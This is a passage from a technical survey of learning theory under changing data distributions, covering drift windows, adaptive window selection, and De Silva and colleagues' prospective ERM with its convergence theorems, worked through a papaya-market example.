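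Hanneke also proves that no single frozen learner succeeds on every process that meets the condition, at least for inputs as rich as the real numbers. A learner that keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs can succeed on all of them. Seeing the label after each prediction helps further. For example, suppose that the market sells one variety of papaya at a time and that all fruit of a variety tastes alike. The first variety lasts one day, and each new one lasts twice as long as the one before. A frozen predictor has no data on later varieties, but a newcomer who keeps tasting makes at most one mistake per variety, or ten in the first 1,023 days. No statistical test can reliably determine from data whether a process allows learning in any of these settings, so the learner has to assume that it does.

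Hanneke's results concern the limit, whereas *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) bounds the number of mistakes. In its setting, a fixed, noise-free rule labels inputs whose distribution changes up to n − 1 times without warning. An adversary picks the times and the new distributions after seeing everything so far, and the learner sees each label only after predicting it. The paper defines an *epoch dimension*, the largest number of yes-or-no questions the adversary can ask in n batches such that every combination of answers fits some rule in the class. The adversary must fix each batch before seeing any answer to it, but can base it on answers to earlier batches.

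With a single batch, the epoch dimension is the VC dimension. For rules that call a papaya tasty above some softness cut-off, it equals n, the number of epochs, because after each shift the adversary can move the inputs to the middle of the range in which the cut-off may still lie. For half-spaces in d dimensions, which label points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on, it is dn + 1. Any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to the epoch dimension, and Aberlé and colleagues give a learner that makes at most 12·(1 + ln T) times that dimension in T steps. For the cut-off rules with ten epochs and a million steps, that is at most about 1,780 mistakes, or 0.2% of predictions.

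### The best window when the rule drifts

Under concept drift, old data eventually describe a rule that no longer holds. The simplest response is to run ERM on only the latest r points. Let ν be the VC dimension of the class, and suppose that no rule's risk changes by more than Δ from one step to the next. Data from k steps ago can then misstate a rule's current risk by at most kΔ, so the drift error of the window is at most rΔ. Its statistical error is of order √(ν/r). With constants set to one, the total is

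√(ν/r) + rΔ.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = (ν/4Δ²)^(1/3). At this window the statistical error is exactly twice the drift error, and the total error is about 1.9·(νΔ)^(1/3). For ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window has about 2,900 points and the total error is about 0.09.

| Window r | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
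| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

A window three times too short or too long is tolerable, but one ten times too long makes the error much larger. Because the error scales with the cube root of the drift rate, slightly slower drift helps little, and halving the error requires drift eight times as slow. The error does not go to zero as data accumulate, because this method gains nothing from data older than the best window.

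These rates took about two decades to reach their present form. In 1991, David Helmbold and Philip Long began with the case where the input distribution is fixed and the labels follow a noise-free rule that drifts. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises their result for windows of recent data. Suppose the window is long enough for an error of ε, and the rules that labelled its examples disagree with the current rule on at most a fraction ε/24 of inputs, on average over the window. Then the rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the window errs on the next point with probability at most ε.

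Drift is much less damaging without noise, because a bad rule soon makes a mistake that exposes it. The statistical error is then close to ν/r, the best window is √(ν/Δ), and the error is 2·√(νΔ). With the numbers above, the best window is 1,000 points and the error is 0.02 instead of 0.09. Helmbold and Long showed that for some classes, including half-spaces, no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate by more than a constant factor.

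Peter Bartlett extended the problem in 1992 to drift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Long then obtained the (νΔ)^(1/3) rate for this case, and Rakesh Barve and Long proved it is the best possible. They measured drift by the L₁ distance, which adds up all differences in probability between two distributions. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaced this with the *discrepancy*, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the class. If all papayas turned from green to yellow overnight, the L₁ distance would be as large as it can be, but the discrepancy would be zero for a newcomer whose rules use only softness, and the newcomer would have no reason to throw away the old data.

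The definition of Δ above already uses the discrepancy, but the choice of constants still makes the result look better than it is. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound, the term that makes the guarantee hold with 95% probability adds another 0.05 at a window of 2,900.

A good window also helps little if the best rule on it can't be computed. For half-spaces with noisy labels, this computation can be hard even when the distribution is fixed. Hanneke and colleagues gave a fast algorithm that nearly attains the square-root rate for noise-free half-spaces through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) allows each label to be flipped with an unknown probability below one half. Its algorithm uses windows of about Δ^(−2/3) points and achieves an excess error of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, where γ is the margin separating the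 points from the boundary.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window needs Δ, which is rarely known. Without noise, Hanneke and colleagues could choose the window from the data instead. Their learner looks for the longest recent stretch on which some rule in the class makes only a few mistakes, about ν up to logarithmic factors. If the true rule had not changed, it would make no mistakes, so a growing number of mistakes is evidence of drift. The method fails with noise, because mistakes then occur even without drift.

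*Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015), which treats data that both drift and depend on one another, is the source of the open question whether a learner can choose the window adaptively in general. Mazzetto and Upfal answered it for independent data with an algorithm that never estimates the drift. It could hardly do so, since it has only one data point from the present distribution. Instead it asks at each stage whether doubling the window would help:

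1. Start with the latest point, so r = 1.
2. For every rule in the class, compare its average loss on the latest r points with its average loss on the latest 2r, and take the largest difference.
3. If this difference is below a threshold that shrinks roughly as 1/√r, double r and repeat.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, or too few points remain to double again, stop and run ERM on the latest r points.

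The comparison works because both averages use at least r points, so the learner can measure their difference accurately even though it can't measure the drift error itself. If the difference is small, doubling the window adds less drift error than it removes in statistical error. A large difference means a substantial change happened within the last 2r steps, and every longer window would include it.

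For yes-or-no classification, a single run of ERM can find the largest difference. The learner takes the latest 2r points, flips the labels of the newer half and looks for the rule with the fewest errors. Flipping the labels turns errors on the newer half into correct answers, so this is the rule whose performance has changed most between the two halves. The method requires the class to contain the opposite of each of its rules.

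Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a term that grows as the logarithm of a logarithm. If there is no drift, the algorithm very probably uses more than half of the data, and it recovers the i.i.d. rate up to a constant factor and the same slowly growing term. They show that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

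The constants matter in practice. Suppose the newcomer again has 10,000 tastings, and the market reversed 1,000 tastings ago. Any rule's average loss can differ by at most 0.5 between two windows that share half their points. With the theory's two unspecified constants set to one and a failure probability of 5%, the threshold at r = 2,048 is 0.54, so the algorithm can't stop there or earlier. It continues to 8,192 tastings, about seven eighths of them from before the reversal, and ERM picks the old rule. The theorem still holds, because its bound is above 1 for samples this small and any rule satisfies it.

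A less cautious threshold of 2/√r would work well here. At r = 512 the expected difference is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.09, so the window doubles. At r = 1,024 the difference is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.06, so the algorithm stops there, with only 24 old tastings in the window. The doubling procedure is therefore sensible, but a user would have to tune the threshold and give up the formal guarantee.

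The adaptive window can also use old data when small changes keep reversing, which a bound on the drift per step doesn't account for. In an example by Mazzetto and Upfal, labels in two tiny regions of the input flip back and forth, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step, but no past distribution is further than Δ from the present one. For Δ = 0.001, a method that assumes the changes add up gets an error of about 0.1, while the adaptive window can use the whole record and get close to 0.001.

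### When old data help and then hurt

Windows treat old data as a nuisance to cut off at some point. De Silva examines more closely what happens as a learner adds older points to a fixed set of current ones. The example has two classes with means −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The learner has 100 current points, adds m old ones whose class means are 1.6 higher, and places its cut-off midway between the two estimated class means. The mean squared error of this cut-off is

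(1.6·m/(100 + m))² + 100/(100 + m).

The second term is the variance, which falls from the first old point onwards. The squared bias in the first term starts from zero and grows slowly at first, so a little old data always helps. With m = 24, the mean squared error is 0.90, down from 1.00 with no old data. With m = 200 it is 1.47. (De Silva puts the minimum at m = 28, but the curve is so flat there that the two classification errors differ only in the sixth decimal place.)

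More generally, if the old data are a distance s away and there are n current points, adding old data eventually hurts when s exceeds σ/√(2n), where σ is the standard deviation. Here this limit is 0.71. The limit falls with more current data, so smaller differences begin to matter.

The effect on classification error in this example is tiny: the error is 30.94% with no old data, 30.93% at the minimum and 30.98% at m = 200. De Silva's experiments with neural networks show larger effects. With 100 current images of birds and cats, adding 2,000 images of the same two classes rotated by 60° or 135° gave a higher error than adding none. Adding more and more sketches to a set of photographs first lowered the error and then raised it. Data augmentation, pretraining and tuning the training settings all lowered the error overall, but it still rose once there was too much old or foreign data. But images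 of the same classes from a similar collection kept helping however many De Silva added.

Giving old data less weight works better than dropping them. In the Gaussian example, suppose the learner takes a weighted average of two estimated cut-offs, one from the current points and one from an unlimited supply of old points. The best weight for the old estimate is 0.28, which gives a mean squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.90 at best for pooling. De Silva finds that with the best weights, additional old data never hurt in this model. Finding those weights requires knowing which points are old and having spare current data for validation. Time stamps show which points are old, but not how much they differ from current ones.

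### Weights chosen by similarity

A window is a crude set of weights, equal for the latest r points and zero for the rest. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proposed choosing weights to minimise their error bound directly. They applied them to the successive predictors that an online algorithm produces, which turns the choice into a standard quadratic optimisation problem. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, develop the idea for time series that may be neither stationary nor mixing. Give the loss at step t a weight qₜ, with the weights summing to 1. The discrepancy of the weighted sample is then

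sup over h of | L_{T+1}(h) − Σ qₜ·Lₜ(h) |,

where Lₜ(h) is the expected loss of predictor h at step t given everything before it. Low discrepancy means that the weighted past resembles the next step for every predictor in the class. The learner must balance this against the number of points it effectively uses, which is 1/Σqₜ².

The formula does not require weights to decline with age. With the alternating labels, a learner about to predict on an odd day could give equal weight to all earlier odd days and none to even ones. Its discrepancy would be zero, but half the sample would go unused. Such weights are hard to find because the next step's loss is unknown. A common workaround is to assume that the next step resembles the latest few and match the weights to those. But the latest few steps include both odd and even days, so this assumption hides the alternation the learner needs to use.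 Mazzetto and Upfal note that discrepancies between periods are much easier to estimate when each period has many data points.

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses no window. It estimates the latest true value of a signal from a sequence of noisy measurements. The algorithm applies a wavelet transform, which expresses the measurements as a sum of short patterns at different scales, each multiplied by a coefficient. It shrinks every coefficient towards zero, removes those too small to stand out from the noise, and transforms back. With the simplest wavelets, whose patterns are steps, its guarantee matches Mazzetto and Upfal's. For classification, it runs ERM once, while their method runs it a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

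Higher-order wavelets can represent trends compactly, whereas averages over a recent window estimate them badly. Suppose the true value rises by 0.01 per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A moving average lags by half its length, so its best length is only about 22 steps, where its bias and standard error add up to 0.32. A straight line fitted to the last 1,000 steps has no lag, and its standard error at the latest step is about 0.06. Baby and colleagues can't guarantee that general wavelets will do at least as well as the simple ones, but they give a special family with a similar safeguard. In their simulations, the higher-order wavelets estimated the latest value better than earlier methods.

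### Why windows fail on fast alternation

All these methods learn from the recent past, which works only if the recent past resembles the present. With the alternating labels, the previous step resembles the present least.

This example uses the process with noise level θ = 0.1, but the two labellings alternate in blocks of a chosen length. A learner retrains at every step by picking whichever labelling better fits the latest five points, then predicts the next label. Averaging the error over every position in a block gives the learner's exact long-run error.

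| Steps per block | Retrained on the latest five points | Best fixed rule | Learner that knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

After each switch, the learner needs about three steps before most of its latest five points come from the new labelling. This delay hardly affects the error in blocks of 500, but more than doubles it in the blocks of 20 that De Silva uses to argue for time-aware predictors. When the labels flip at every step, three of the latest five points come from the wrong labelling, so retraining does worse than random guessing.

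Changing the window length doesn't help. A long window contains both labellings in nearly equal numbers, and a window of one point always contains the wrong one. The adaptive algorithm has no good length to choose, because the risk of some rules changes by 0.8 from one step to the next.

### Frozen and retrained models

A time-agnostic learner that fails in De Silva and colleagues' sense may still work in practice, because prospective risk evaluates today's predictor on the entire future, as though nobody would ever retrain it. In the table, with blocks of 500 steps, any time-agnostic predictor has a prospective risk of 0.50, but an operator who retrains at every step sees an error of 0.11.

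De Silva replies that methods such as follow-the-leader and online gradient descent still output, at any given moment, one predictor for all future times. Later updates will change its parameters, but the current predictor contains no forecast of those changes. De Silva is right that updating differs from anticipating, but it doesn't follow that anticipating is necessary when the next update will arrive before the predictor goes out of date.

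Whether retraining on recent data will work depends largely on how soon labels arrive. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. In the drift bounds, a delay of D steps can raise the error by as much as DΔ. For Δ = 0.00001, a delay of 10,000 steps adds up to 0.10 to the 0.09 that the best window achieves. Delay is worse when the data alternate. If they alternate in blocks of 20 steps and labels arrive 20 steps late, the learner is always one full block behind, and its error rises from 0.22 to 0.78.

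The same arithmetic applies to predictions far ahead, because the bounds for windows concern only the present or the next step, and each further step can add another Δ. After 100,000 steps, a frozen predictor has no guarantee left. Prospective risk is the right measure when someone must make a decision now whose results depend on the distant future, such as where to plant an orchard, and can't wait for a retrained model.

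A fair comparison would also let the time-aware learner retrain, since a model that takes time as an input need not be frozen. If the process drifts slowly and without a pattern, the time input may then add little except more parameters to fit. It is more useful when the process alternates quickly and regularly, because it supplies information that recent data can't.

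## Prospective empirical risk minimisation: time as an input, and what is proved

Ordinary ERM trains on pairs of an input and a label. *Prospective ERM*, which De Silva and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on triples (s, xₛ, yₛ), where s is the time of the observation. It picks a function h(s, x) of time and input with a low average loss on these triples, and its prediction for an input x at a future time t′ is h(t′, x). In the papaya market, the newcomer would record the date of each tasting and could then make a prediction for a soft papaya on any later date.

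Such a function is equivalent to a sequence of rules, h = (h₁, h₂, …), including rules for times that haven't come yet. The average loss of such a sequence on the first m data points is

eₘ(h) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(xₛ), yₛ), with s running from 1 to m.

In its simplest form, prospective ERM picks the sequence with the lowest eₜ(h) from a class of sequences. Ordinary ERM is the special case in which each sequence in the class repeats a single rule.

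After t steps, the training error depends only on the rules h₁ to hₜ, but future predictions will use hₜ₊₁ onwards. Only the hypothesis class connects the earlier rules to the later ones, by restricting which sequences are allowed. For example, if every sequence in the class repeats with period two, the rule for step 1,001 is also the rule for step 1, so we can test it on past data. Without such a connection, a low training error is no evidence that the later rules will predict well.

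### Earlier models of the change itself

Statisticians and learning theorists modelled change long before this. In *varying-coefficient* regression, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out in general form in 1993, the coefficients are smooth functions of another variable, such as time. In 1996, Peter Bartlett, Shai Ben-David and Sanjeev Kulkarni studied learners that estimate a whole sequence of labelling functions. They restricted how the sequence may change, for instance to rare jumps or small steps.

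Yoav Freund and Yishay Mansour assumed that the distribution drifts at a constant rate. Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that this assumption led to better bounds than only limiting the size of each step. If the distribution moves at a constant rate in a straight line from one extreme to another, the risk of every fixed rule is a linear function of time, and a learner can extrapolate it. If the learner fits a line by least squares to a rule's last n losses, its forecast for the next step is a weighted sum of those losses, with a weight of about 4/n on the newest and −2/n on the oldest. Roughly the oldest third get negative weights, because high losses long ago, followed by lower ones, mean the fitted line slopes down and forecasts still lower losses. A window of recent data cannot extrapolate in this way, because its weights are never negative.

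Prospective learning is meant to be a more general theory, covering any stochastic process and the whole future instead of the next step. According to Konrad Kording, he, Timothy Verstynen and Joshua Vogelstein spent about three years trying to formulate what they felt was missing from theories of biological and artificial intelligence. De Silva and colleagues posted a first version in January 2022 under the collective name "The Future Learning Collective".

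In the 2023 conference version, De Silva and colleagues defined learnability but gave no learner with a guarantee. Their definition required a learner's risk to be within ε of the risk of a reference sequence, which could be the best possible one or a chance-level one. With the chance-level reference, a learner that did much better than chance would have failed the definition. The 2024 NeurIPS paper corrected this by requiring a weak learner to beat chance by a margin. It also proved that the risk of prospective ERM converges to the Bayes risk under two conditions.

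### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of De Silva and colleagues concerns a more cautious learner than the one above. It looks at the average loss over many initial stretches, or prefixes, of the data, and picks the sequence whose worst average is lowest:

ĥ = the h in Hₜ that minimises max eₘ(h) over uₜ ≤ m ≤ t.

The classes H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ … grow with time because a learner with little data should choose from few sequences. The shortest prefix has length uₜ, which is at most t and grows without limit, so very short prefixes eventually drop out.

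The first condition is *consistency*:

E[ inf Rₜ(h) − R⋆ₜ ] → 0, with the infimum over h in Hₜ.

In words, the growing classes must eventually contain sequences whose prospective risk is close to the Bayes risk. The expectation is over past data because both risks depend on it. A class of fixed rules fails this condition on the alternating labels.

The second condition is *uniform concentration*:

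E[ max | ℓ̄ₜ(h) − max eₘ(h) | ] ≤ γₜ, with γₜ → 0,

where the outer maximum is over all h in Hₜ and the inner one over uₜ ≤ m ≤ t. In words, the worst past average must reveal the long-run future loss, and it must do so for every sequence in the class at once.

If a finite family of processes satisfies both conditions with the same classes, uₜ and γₜ, then prospective ERM is a strong learner for that family. Enlarging the classes makes one condition easier to meet, because they can come closer to the Bayes risk, but makes the other harder, because it adds sequences whose past averages may mislead.

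Consistency depends on how the Bayes risk is defined. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) defines it as the lowest risk within Hₜ. The first condition then holds automatically, and the theorem compares prospective ERM only with the best sequence in its class, much as the classical guarantee does. Under this definition, a learner restricted to fixed rules would count as optimal on the alternating labels even though its risk is 1/2.

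### Why the worst prefix matters

The long-run loss ℓ̄ₜ is a limit superior, so the average loss over the whole record can be far below it, as it was when two opposite labellings, A and B, alternated in phases of doubling length. The three kinds of fixed rule compare as follows at step 1,023, when an A phase has just ended.

| Rule | Average over all 1,023 steps | Worst average from step 256 on | Long-run loss |
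|---|---|---|---|
| Fits A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fits B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always 1 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary ERM picks the rule that fits A, even though that rule had been wrong 341 times by step 511, the end of the previous B phase, for an average error of 0.67. A learner that minimises the worst average error over a range of prefixes includes this prefix in its comparison, so it picks "always 1", the best fixed rule. The range has to start before about step 680, while the rule that fits A still has an average error above 1/2.

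De Silva and colleagues remark that an implementation can set uₜ = t, which removes the maximum and leaves the plain average eₜ(h). They say this changes only the amount of data needed, and De Silva repeats the claim in his thesis. The claim holds when running averages converge, as they do for periodic processes, but not in general.

The earlier process with coin tosses and phases of 2^(k²) steps is a counterexample if each toss now decides between labellings A and B. The Bayes risk is again 1/2, and "always 1" achieves it. The class containing only the three kinds of rule in the table satisfies both conditions of Theorem 1, provided that uₜ grows slowly enough for the range to include more and more phases. The worst-average learner then settles on "always 1" or its opposite. At the end of a phase, the plain version instead picks the labelling that held during that phase, which has a training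 error near zero but a long-run loss of 1.

In all the experiments in the 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues tested a learner that uses the plain average. The theorem therefore covers this learner only on processes where running averages settle down.

### The proof

The argument resembles the classical one, in which ERM comes within 2ε of the best rule because it does at least as well on the sample as any competitor. Here the competitor is a reference sequence h° that is nearly optimal for the future.

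1. **A reference.** Pick a small margin η. By consistency, at some time j the class contains a sequence h°, chosen from the data up to j, whose prospective risk is on average within η of the Bayes risk. Its running averages may stay above its long-run loss for a while, but beyond some point their highest value exceeds that loss by less than η on average. Since the classes only grow, h° remains available at every later time t.

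2. **Concentration.** For every sequence in Hₜ, the long-run loss is at most the worst past average plus a gap, and by the second condition the expected gap is at most γₜ. The learner picks ĥ after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all sequences at once.

3. **Comparison.** The learner minimises the worst past average, so ĥ has a worst average no higher than that of h°.

Together these steps give

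ℓ̄ₜ(ĥ) ≤ max eₘ(ĥ) + gap ≤ max eₘ(h°) + gap ≤ sup eₘ(h°) + gap,

where each maximum is over uₜ ≤ m ≤ t and the supremum is over all m ≥ uₜ, including the future. By the first step, the expected value of that supremum is at most 2η above the expected Bayes risk at time j.

The Bayes risk at time t may be lower than at time j, because the learner has more information. But the expected Bayes risk never rises as data accumulate and can't go below zero, so it converges. If j is late enough, it falls by less than η after time j. The expected prospective risk of ĥ is then at most 3η + γₜ above the expected Bayes risk.

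A learner's prospective risk is never below the Bayes risk, so if the expected excess is close to zero, a large excess is unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the excess is above ε is at most (3η + γₜ)/ε. For example, if the expected excess is 0.001, the probability that the risk is more than 0.05 above the Bayes risk is at most 2%. For a finite family of processes, it is enough to wait until the learner has reached the required accuracy on every process.

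The published proof is longer because it shows that the excess tends to zero along almost every history. It adapts Hanneke's techniques, which require the probabilities of error to have a finite sum. To keep the sum finite, the paper's learner uses an earlier class H with index iₜ ≤ t, and may keep the same class for many steps. Strong learnability doesn't require convergence along almost every history, so the argument with expected values is enough.

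De Silva's thesis restates the theorem and arranges the proof more clearly around the same three steps, but two of its details are wrong. One is that it requires both iₜ ≤ t and a finite sum of √γ over the indices iₜ, with one term for each time step. If γₜ falls like 1/√t, a typical rate for averages, each term is at least t^(−1/4), so the sum is infinite. The 2024 proof avoids this problem because each class enters its sum only once.

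The other mistake is the claim that the Bayes risk never rises as data accumulate, which is true only on average. In the two-grower market with Bayes risks of 0.10 and 0.40, suppose the same rule is best for both growers. The Bayes risk is then 0.25 before the first tasting, and it rises to 0.40 in half of all histories. Neither mistake affects the theorem, because the argument above uses only expected values.

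### Countable classes

Theorem 1 leaves open when its second condition holds. Theorem 2 shows that if some countable class of sequences satisfies the consistency condition for a finite family of processes, then there are finite classes Hₜ, starting points uₜ and error levels γₜ that satisfy both conditions.

The proof starts with a single sequence. For any starting point u, the worst average loss between steps u and t approaches the worst average loss over the whole future from u as t grows. This second quantity approaches the long-run loss as u grows. With finitely many sequences and finitely many processes, there is a time by which all of these quantities are probably close to their limits. The learner waits until then, adds more sequences to its class, and waits again.

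How slowly the class must grow depends on the sequences in it. Suppose one labelling, A, always holds, and the countable class contains "A forever" and, for every n, "A until step 10ⁿ, then B". At step 100, a learner that had admitted the first 100 sequences would find dozens with no errors so far but a long-run loss of 1. The learner can safely admit the n-th sequence only well after step 10ⁿ, when the errors show up in its average loss. The proof sketch in the main text of De Silva's thesis uses the first t sequences at time t, which would fail here. The full proof in the appendix adds sequences only after the earlier classes have reached their target accuracy.

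Theorem 2 is thus an existence result and gives no rate. The right pace of growth depends on how fast the averages converge under each process in the family. A practitioner who doesn't know the process can't determine that pace from the data.

### Periodic data

Suppose the data are independent and their distribution repeats every T steps. Let G be a set of ordinary rules, and let the class contain every sequence of rules from G that repeats with period T. The training loss is then a sum of T parts, one for each phase of the cycle, and each part depends on only one rule. Prospective ERM is therefore the same as running ordinary ERM T times, each time on the roughly t/T data points from one phase, such as all the Mondays in a weekly cycle.

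The gain can appear quickly. De Silva and colleagues work out the exact expected risk for the normal distributions that shift back and forth, when the learner places a separate cut-off for each phase midway between the two estimated class means. With t steps in all and t/2 in each phase, the risk is

Φ( −(μ/σ) · √( (t/2) / (t/2 + 1) ) ),

which tends to the Bayes risk Φ(−μ/σ). With μ = σ = 1, it is 0.21 after four steps, one from each class in each phase, and 0.17 after 20. With a shift of 2, no fixed cut-off can have a risk below 0.26 however much data it uses.

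For general classes, they adapt a bound from Jonathan Baxter's work on learning several related tasks. Prospective ERM comes within 2ε of the best periodic sequence with probability at least 1 − δ if

t ≥ max{ (64/ε²) · ln(4C/δ), 16T/ε² }.

Here C is a *covering number*, the smallest number of sequences such that every sequence in the class is close to one of them. It is at most the number of sequences in the class.

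In the alternating-label example with two inputs, T = 2 and G has four rules, so there are 16 sequences. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 6,400 · ln(1,280), or about 45,800, and the second is 3,200. The first term is larger, so the learner needs about 45,800 steps for a guarantee that its risk is within 0.20 of the best.

| Calculation | Steps for an excess of at most 0.20, with 95% probability |
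|---|---|
| Published bound | 45,800 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for 16 sequences | 323 |
| Direct calculation for noise level θ = 0.1 | at most 24 |

The first gap arises because the published bound is designed for infinite classes and therefore has large constants. Generality doesn't explain the gap, since Hoeffding's inequality also covers every possible pair of distributions. In the last row, ERM has to find the more likely label for each of two inputs in each of two phases. After 24 steps, with ties broken at random, it has all four labels right with probability above 95%, and its risk then equals the Bayes risk.

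The bound is more useful for showing how the required number of steps grows with the period T. The growth is at most linear, because C is at most the number of rules raised to the power T. With four rules, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 69 steps per phase. For a daily process with a yearly cycle and a separate rule for each date, that comes to about 25,500 days, or 70 years. A learner with less data needs further assumptions, such as that neighbouring dates have similar rules.

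Not knowing the period adds surprisingly few steps to the number required if the period is short. With four rules and any period up to ten, there are 1,398,100 sequences to choose from, and the number of steps required rises from 323 to about 890, apart from a small correction for incomplete cycles. De Silva and colleagues note that if G is countable, the class of all sequences with a finite period is also countable, and Theorem 2 then applies to any finite family of periodic processes.

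### Memorising the past

Making time an input doesn't by itself produce forecasts. Suppose the class contains every function of t and x, and the labels alternate without noise for 1,000 steps. The correct sequence of predictors and one that is wrong from step 1,001 onwards both have zero training error, so ERM can return either. More data don't help, because however many steps are observed, the class contains a sequence that fits them all and is wrong afterwards.

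This class satisfies the consistency condition because it contains the optimal sequence. It violates uniform concentration because at every time some sequence has a worst past average of 0 and a long-run loss of 1. A learner with a separate rule for every step is like a learner in the periodic case fitting a cycle as long as the whole record. It visits each phase only once, but would need 69 visits to each.

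De Silva sums up the theory by writing that the failures of time-agnostic ERM show that time is a necessary input, and that Theorem 1 "shows it is sufficient". The claim of sufficiency holds only under the theorem's conditions.

In practice, the class usually consists of neural networks that receive an encoding of time, and most of the restriction on how the rule may change comes from that encoding. De Silva acknowledges that the theorem covers a learner that finds the true minimum, and that training a finite network by gradient descent may not find it. No one has shown that the networks in the experiments satisfy uniform concentration either.

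### How much the conditions assume

In classical theory, a finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence for every distribution, and a user can check the dimension without seeing any data. Theorem 1 instead assumes its counterpart to uniform convergence, a strong condition that the future loss of every candidate can be estimated from past averages. De Silva calls the theorem's two conditions direct analogues of the pillars of PAC theory, and they do play the same parts in the proof. But no known measure of complexity guarantees the second condition for a useful range of processes, and he lists finding one among the open problems.

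The restriction to finite families also makes the result weaker than it looks. Instead of using ERM, a learner that knows a finite list of candidate processes can assign them equal probabilities, update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose the sequence with the lowest expected loss under the resulting mixture. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the mixture's forecasts of the entire future converge to those of the true process. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, this learner's risk converges to the Bayes risk without either of the theorem's conditions, so every finite family is strongly learnable. Theorem 1 adds that ERM can achieve this without calculating those probabilities, provided someone has chosen suitable classes and starting points.

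Most families of practical interest are infinite. Even the alternating labels form an infinite family if the noise level can take any value between 0 and 1/2. The periodic bound covers that family because it holds for any distributions in the T phases, and in this respect it is the stronger result.

The 2024 definition requires one waiting time for the whole family of processes, so no learner can satisfy it for all periods at once. Whatever the waiting time is, some process has a period twice as long, and by then the learner has seen only half of its phases. The formal definition in the thesis removes this obstacle by letting the waiting time depend on the process, but De Silva still proves both theorems only for finite families.

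### Errors in the near future

The long-run average is unaffected by any finite stretch of errors, so De Silva and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to discounted losses. The extension requires a constant c such that, for every sequence in the class, the discounted excess over the Bayes risk is at most c times the long-run excess.

That condition rules out the sequences that cause the problem. A sequence that is wrong for the next 50 steps and perfect afterwards has a long-run excess of zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no noise, its discounted excess is 0.995, so no value of c satisfies the condition. For independent data with period T and sequences of the same period, c = T is always enough, because an error in any phase recurs every cycle and contributes at least 1/T of its size to the long-run average. The guarantee therefore extends to the near future in the periodic case.

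Bai and colleagues replace the long-run average with a weighted sum of future losses, whose weights add up to 1 and never increase with distance into the future. They cite Theorem 1 as the guarantee for this version, but the 2024 proof covers such weights only under the extra condition on c.

Their training criterion takes the weighted losses that followed each past moment and adds them up over all past moments. If each loss uses the rule for its own time, step s has a total weight of w(1) + … + w(s − 1), where w(i) is the weight of a loss i steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, this total reaches 0.90 by step 23 and then approaches 1. Apart from giving less weight to the first few dozen steps, the learner therefore minimises almost a plain average of the losses over its whole record, however heavily the evaluation weights the near future.

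## Which changes can be predicted from the past

Making time an input helps only if the change follows a pattern that is visible in past data and continues into the future. Labels that alternate every day follow such a pattern, but if the same labels come in random order, adding the date only gives the model more ways to overfit. In the usual benchmarks for continual learning, where a model is trained on one task after another, the order of tasks isn't predictable, which is partly why De Silva and colleagues built their own test problems.

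### Regular, random and unprecedented change

Suppose the papaya market is always in one of two states. In state A, all soft papayas are tasty and no firm ones are. In state B, the reverse is true. The table gives long-run error rates for four ways the market might switch. In the last row, the learner chooses its rule on day 1,000, just before the switch.

| When the market switches | Fixed rule chosen by ERM | Rule based on the date | Rule based on the latest tasting |
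|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 days | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Each day with probability 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Each day with probability 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Once, after 1,000 days in state A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the market switches equally often. A newcomer who assumes that today's state is the same as yesterday's is wrong once per switch in both. Knowing the date lets the newcomer avoid that error in the first market but doesn't help in the second. The newcomer can soon tell from the data which market it is, because with random switching a block has only about a 1 in 53 chance of lasting exactly 20 days, and two blocks in a row have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of doing so.

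The single break is different, because nothing in the first 1,000 days distinguishes this market from one that stays in state A for ever. If a rule chosen on day 1,000 ignores later tastings, its error rates in the two markets add up to 1, so it can't do well in both. Earlier breaks would have let the newcomer estimate how often breaks happen, but not when the next one will come or what will follow it. De Silva and colleagues note about meta-learning that if tasks arrive in an independent random order, the best guess for the next task is the most common one.

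A learner can extrapolate a trend, but random movement often looks like one. Suppose a price goes up or down by 1 each day with equal probability. The best forecast for 1,000 days ahead is today's price, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 32. A learner that fits a straight line to the last 1,000 days and continues its slope from today's price has a typical error of 47.

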